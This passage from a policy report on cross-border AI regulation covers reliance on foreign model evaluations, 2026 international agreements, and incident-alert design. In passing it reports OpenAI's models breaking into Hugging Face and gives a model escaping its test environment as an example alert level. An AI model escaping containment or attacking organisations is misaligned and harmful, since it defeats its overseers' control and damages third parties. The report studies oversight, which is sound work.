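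Version 4.1 is better at long tasks than version 4.0. The permissions cover only version 4.0, so the host regulators have to decide again. Averna's institute runs the attack 30 times, because 10 runs had left a wide margin of error. The new version succeeds in 26 of the 30 runs. Corland checks the Kiswahili filter and finds that it still works.

Both host regulators accept these findings but reach different decisions. Belmar limits version 4.1 to customers whose identity the developer has checked. Corland permits general use because few of its hospitals have networks that an outsider could reach. Each decision is reasonable for the country that made it, but a criminal could open an account in Corland and attack a hospital in Belmar. Sharing the tests saved each country about three weeks of work but didn't resolve their disagreement about this cross-border danger. To do that, they would also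 need to agree on how to respond to the findings.

### One error in many countries

One objection to reliance is that an authority's mistake spreads to every country that relies on its evaluations, as the FAA's did with the 737 MAX.

Occasional retests would reduce the danger a good deal. Suppose the home institute has missed a serious flaw, and a retest by a host regulator would find it 80% of the time. If each of ten host regulators retests one model in five, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is

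1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.8)^10 ≈ 0.83

or 83%. On average they run two retests per model between them, instead of ten. They would do better still by taking turns, so that exactly two of them retest every model. The chance of finding the flaw would then be 1 − 0.2^2, or 96%, for the same amount of work.

These figures assume that each retest succeeds or fails independently, so some host regulators should design their own tests instead of copying the home institute's. They also have to tell each other what they find.

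### The home state's advantage

Reliance on a foreign evaluation can also favour the home state, whose institute chooses the questions and usually gets the model first. The home government can stop sharing, a risk that the September dispute over AISI's access showed.

The EU-US agreement on factories has a partial remedy. Either side can ask the other to inspect a particular factory and look into particular issues. The other must say within 15 days whether it will. If it declines, the side that asked can inspect the factory itself. Similarly, a host regulator could ask a home institute to include a test of local hospital software, and insist on access if the institute refused.

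This works between the EU and the United States partly because each has factories the other wants to inspect. Most host states have no frontier developer, so they have less to offer in return. A home government determined to withhold a model would have the stronger position. Reliance suits a host state best when it has some other source of evidence, even if only a test after release.

### When reliance turns into delegation

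A regulator might keep the right to disagree with a foreign evaluation but never use it. If its experts leave and its managers get used to the savings, after a few years it might be unable to tell a good foreign report from a bad one. The foreign institute would then in effect be making the decisions that the regulator signs.

This is probably the most serious of the three objections, because the damage is gradual and can happen without any change in the law. The FDA's experience is somewhat reassuring, since the agency continued to inspect far more factories than it covered through European reports. But GAO found that the FDA was losing investigators faster than it could hire them, and that it carried out 36% fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019. An agency that short of investigators may have to rely on foreign reports.

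A regulator can make it easier to notice when it relies too heavily on a foreign institute's evaluation. It can give written reasons for each decision, as Belmar did, and publish how often it retested a model or departed from the institute's opinion. If it never departs from that opinion, outsiders can ask why. The regulator also needs a few people who can run a test and read the logs. A country that can't afford them would be more honest to join a regional body and tell its voters who makes the decisions.

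### What AI regulators have adopted

Cooperation between AI institutes has progressed about as far as joint assessment, and the results are mostly not tied to decisions. The Network's members have tested models together, and so have the British and American institutes, but neither AISI nor CAISI decides whether a company may release a model. No government appears to have published an agreement that obliges it to accept another country's findings about a frontier model.

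Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to assess certain high-risk AI systems under the Act, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models. For those, the Commission could still give weight to a foreign institute's results when it exercises its own powers, since nothing in the Act clearly forbids this.

The 24-country survey by Qiao and colleagues suggests that recognition of foreign evaluations is at an early stage. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements on an indicator that combines mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and enforcement across borders. The indicator doesn't show how many had arrangements for recognition specifically, and it isn't limited to tests of frontier models.

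Qiao and colleagues recommend starting with shared methods and joint evaluations. They also want evaluators to report a model's harmful capabilities separately from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on. A host regulator could then accept the finding about capabilities and test the safeguards in its own language.

A host state can rely on a foreign evaluation without waiting for an agreement. Australian law lists the foreign regulators whose decisions can support an application to sell a medical device, but the device must still meet Australia's own safety requirements. An AI regulator could publish a similar list of institutes, with the subjects on which it trusts each one and the evidence it expects.

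## International agreements and bodies

A country can publish a list of trusted institutes on its own, but it needs other countries' cooperation to create a common report format, a hotline for dangerous incidents, or inspections abroad. Governments launched or signed several arrangements in 2026 that touch on these measures. As far as is publicly known, none gives a national regulator the right to see a model or another country's test results.

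| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it obliges them to do | What a regulator can get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies that choose to report | Nothing | Companies' own accounts of their safety practices |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Report every year | Evidence that rival governments can all cite |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Nothing | A hearing, including for countries outside every other group |
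| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 signatory countries by 31 July 2026 | No announced duty to test models or report incidents | Possibly common technical standards |
| Call for Control | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nothing | Political backing for mandatory tests |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Voluntary promises, with no penalty | Test findings in a common format, if the signatories deliver |

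### The G7's reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for the code. A company fills in a questionnaire on how it identifies risks, secures its models and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers, which nobody audits.

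The answers can help a regulator in a small country, because a foreign developer might ignore a direct request for the same information. But they describe a company's general practice, so they don't show how a particular model performed on a particular test.

The framework was updated in May 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that it now draws on more sources of data, and that efforts are under way to widen use of the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. A month later, G7 leaders met at Evian in France and did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts.

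France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders, which no host had done before. The discussions covered incident sharing, but the AI commitments that Tanner and colleagues list are about children, such as age-appropriate chatbots and joint measures against AI-generated abuse images. These commitments matter to online-safety regulators but don't help with testing frontier models.

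### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regional groups. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged.

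The panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That seems wise for a body that serves governments as politically far apart as those of the United States and China. But it makes the panel less useful to a regulator with a decision to make, especially since the report covers the whole field and doesn't judge individual models.

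The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where all 193 member states could take part. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computers and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Anyone who wants many countries to join a testing agreement will probably have to offer such help.

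Several participants in a later discussion at Brookings, the Washington think tank, saw the Dialogue's Geneva session as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year term.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation for international cooperation and governance on AI. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31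 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Countries normally have to ratify a treaty after signing before it binds them, so the 37 signatories are not necessarily all members.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a regional communications body with several founding members, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source AI. Common standards could matter to regulators if they included tests of dangerous capabilities, but no plan to include such tests has been announced.

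*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts 10 African countries among WAICO's first 29 signatories, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania have signed since. Some participants at Brookings were therefore wrong to say that it had few African members, at least if they meant countries and not senior figures at the ceremony. They also said that it had no Western members and was more for show than a set of commitments. Their complaint about commitments is fairer. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes President Xi Jinping calling WAICO a milestone in the history of AI, but gives no example of anything a member must do.

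Unlike Western-led groups, WAICO would be an obvious place for Chinese officials to warn other governments about an open-weight model before its release, if they ever wanted to.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

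News reports give different figures for the support behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The text lists 22 leaders, including European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and both the president and prime minister of Finland, so it represents 20 countries and the Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries plus the Commission by the next day. Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the first signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were absent.

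The leaders call for companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

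The word "mandatory" is stronger than the rest of the text. A test is mandatory only if a law or contract requires it, and no signatory promised to pass a law. The call for mandatory testing is most useful to officials who already want such a law and can now cite their head of government's signature.

### What the Paris Declaration promises

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety on 9 November, which about 50 people joined by video. Governments and companies signed the resulting declaration, which the French and Canadian governments call the Paris Call.

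The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Unlike the Canadian text, the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities.

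Some passages commit the signatories to do something, while others only express a view:

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | They "are committed to establishing" one | Who writes it, and by when |
| Test findings | They "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Shared public repository | They agree to create one | Who runs it, and what has to go in it |
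| Outside evaluation | Developers commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop models within their control | When to use them |
| Open-weight models without safeguards | Developers "acknowledge" the risk | Any action |
| Large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments "recognize the need" for clear legal responsibility | Whether anyone will legislate |
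| Incident alerts | All commit to early warning, but only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents | The scale, the contacts and the deadline |
| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to secure, confidential channels | When they will open |

The shutdown promise is among the most specific commitments. It covers training and internal use, so it applies to models that a company never releases. But it does little about open-weight models, which several signatories publish.

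Regulators could gain most from the promise to publish findings. If the British, Canadian and Japanese institutes all reported a model's version, settings and scores in the same way, officials elsewhere could compare the results without writing to each institute. As of February, however, the institutes' international network had not agreed on how flexible a standard report should be. The repository would also hold only public material, so a regulator that needed the attack method or the logs would still have to ask the institute for them.

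*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so the signatories haven't agreed on any test result that would require a company to stop. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

The companies' signatures still have some value. OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises about evaluation and shutdown to nine foreign governments without waiting for their own government. The September dispute over British testing suggests that the companies could abandon those promises if the White House objected.

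Two signatories made a related agreement three days later. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out plans for AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, to share good practice on testing and knowledge of advanced models' capabilities. The statement doesn't mention the Paris meeting and states that it creates no obligations. It is a modest step, but two institutes that already exchange methods could adopt a common format fairly quickly.

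### What a cross-border alert needs

The Paris signatories call rapid alerts "essential" and want to build them on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. They would have to settle at least four things before an alert system could work.

The first is a severity scale, so that officials in different countries agree on which incidents justify an urgent alert. Nuclear regulators use a seven-level scale that rates an event by its harm to people and the environment, the damage inside the plant, and how far the safety systems failed, even if nothing leaked out. AI needs something like that last measure. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a scale based only on casualties would give it the lowest rating.

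A simple scale for AI might look like this:

| Level | Example | Deadline for the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safeguard fails in a test, with no effect outside | None; the developer includes it in a regular report |
| 2 | A model escapes its test environment but harms no one | 72 hours |
| 3 | A model breaks into a real organisation | 24 hours |
| 4 | An attack is spreading, or the developer can't stop the model | Immediately |

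The Hugging Face break-in would be at level 3. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI revealed that its models were involved, so the alert form should let a victim report an attack before anyone knows whose model was responsible.

Each country needs a contact point that is staffed at all hours. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks require every country to have an office that the organisation can reach at any time. A country with no AI institute could give this job to its cybersecurity centre, which may already have staff on call at night. The country would also need a backup contact in case an attack took down the centre's network.

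A reporting deadline stops officials from waiting until they understand everything about an incident. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Later that year governments adopted a convention on early notification, but it requires countries to report "forthwith", and they can disagree about how soon that is. The International Health Regulations set exact limits, giving a country 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to report it if it could be an international emergency. For AI, the deadline could run from when a developer has good reason to suspect its model is involved in an incident, and the first alert could be a few lines long.

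People also have to be able to report without being punished. The Paris Declaration deals with employees, and the European Commission already tells companies that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Countries need reassurance too. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments restricted travel from the region within days. A home state might keep quiet about a dangerous model if it expected every host state to ban its developer's products. Governments could agree not to treat an alert by itself as grounds for a fine, but they could hardly promise not to block a model that was attacking their hospitals.

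A shared scale would also make the reports easier to compare. Participants at the Brookings discussion worried that different methods would make it hard to assess incidents across jurisdictions.

### An agency modelled on the nuclear one

The institution that the Call for Control asks UN members to explore resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar body for superintelligence that could inspect systems and require audits. At a UN Security Council discussion of AI on 23 September 2026, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared AI with the dawn of the atomic age.

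The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, writes safety standards and helps countries use nuclear technology for purposes such as cancer treatment. Its inspectors use measurements, seals and cameras to check a country's declared stock of nuclear material. A similar agency for AI could ask countries to declare their large data centres and training runs. Inspectors could then check the number of chips against sales records and electricity use, and test the finished model.

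Inspection would be a weaker check on AI models than it is on uranium. Stealing uranium leaves the plant with less of it, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A developer may also produce a dangerous model with a training run below the size that must be declared. Inspection would work best on the biggest data centres, which are hard to hide.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency would be ineffective if the two leading AI powers had the same exemption. The UN panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so inspectors who stayed out of both countries would see only about a tenth of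 that computing power.

Standards would be easier to establish. The IAEA's safety standards generally don't bind its members, but many regulators copy them into national rules. An AI agency could likewise publish nonbinding standards for test methods and confidentiality, and a country that disagreed could depart from them.

Judging by what governments asked for in Geneva, most countries would join for a share of the benefits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for "locked-in" access to AI for developing countries. But no agency could guarantee access to American models unless Washington gave up its power to cut off foreigners, which it used in June.

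An agency would also have trouble enforcing its rules against its most important members. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

### Objections and smaller groups

US President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed any international scheme to govern AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Kratsios instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the same meeting for international safeguards, so the administration cannot simply be repeating what those companies want.

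Kratsios's objection to new institutions has merit, because they are slow to build and could use outdated tests to restrict useful work. But it doesn't apply to an alert system or a common report format. Neither would constrain developers much, and American hospitals need warnings about Chinese models as much as anyone.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced others to take sides. China therefore accepts international bodies, and has just founded one, but distrusts those led by its rivals. It would probably also object to inspectors who wanted to see confidential model weights.

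The United States and China are building separate groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories after its June summit. Some participants at Brookings feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would turn AI governance into a contest between two blocs. But Kazakhstan has joined both, and its president also signed the Call for Control.

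Because the two largest home states are unwilling, there is a good case for starting with a smaller group. A few governments with similar secrecy laws and competent institutes could agree on a report format in months, and others could copy it later. Britain and Norway, for example, needed only two signatures. A small group can also drop a bad rule more easily than a body of 193 countries.

A coalition of host states still can't force an American or Chinese developer to open an unreleased model. It may also write rules that suit its own members and then expect poorer countries to adopt them. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A small group could partly address this concern by publishing its methods and paying for outside testers to take part. One speaker at Brookings suggested that the UN coordinate existing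 groups instead of creating new ones.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards. The United States and China are both G20 members, and both would have to agree to them.

Aguirre argues that countries shouldn't wait for international agreements or bodies. Instead, Aguirre says, each country should license developers before they build or release a model and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The EU's market is big enough for that to work, but a small country would do better to act with its neighbours.

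Joint responses to incidents with open-weight models may be the most realistic subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Participants at Brookings suggested this subject, and doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems. The weights of these models are already public, so neither country would have to show the other any secret ones, and a criminal can use the same download against either country.
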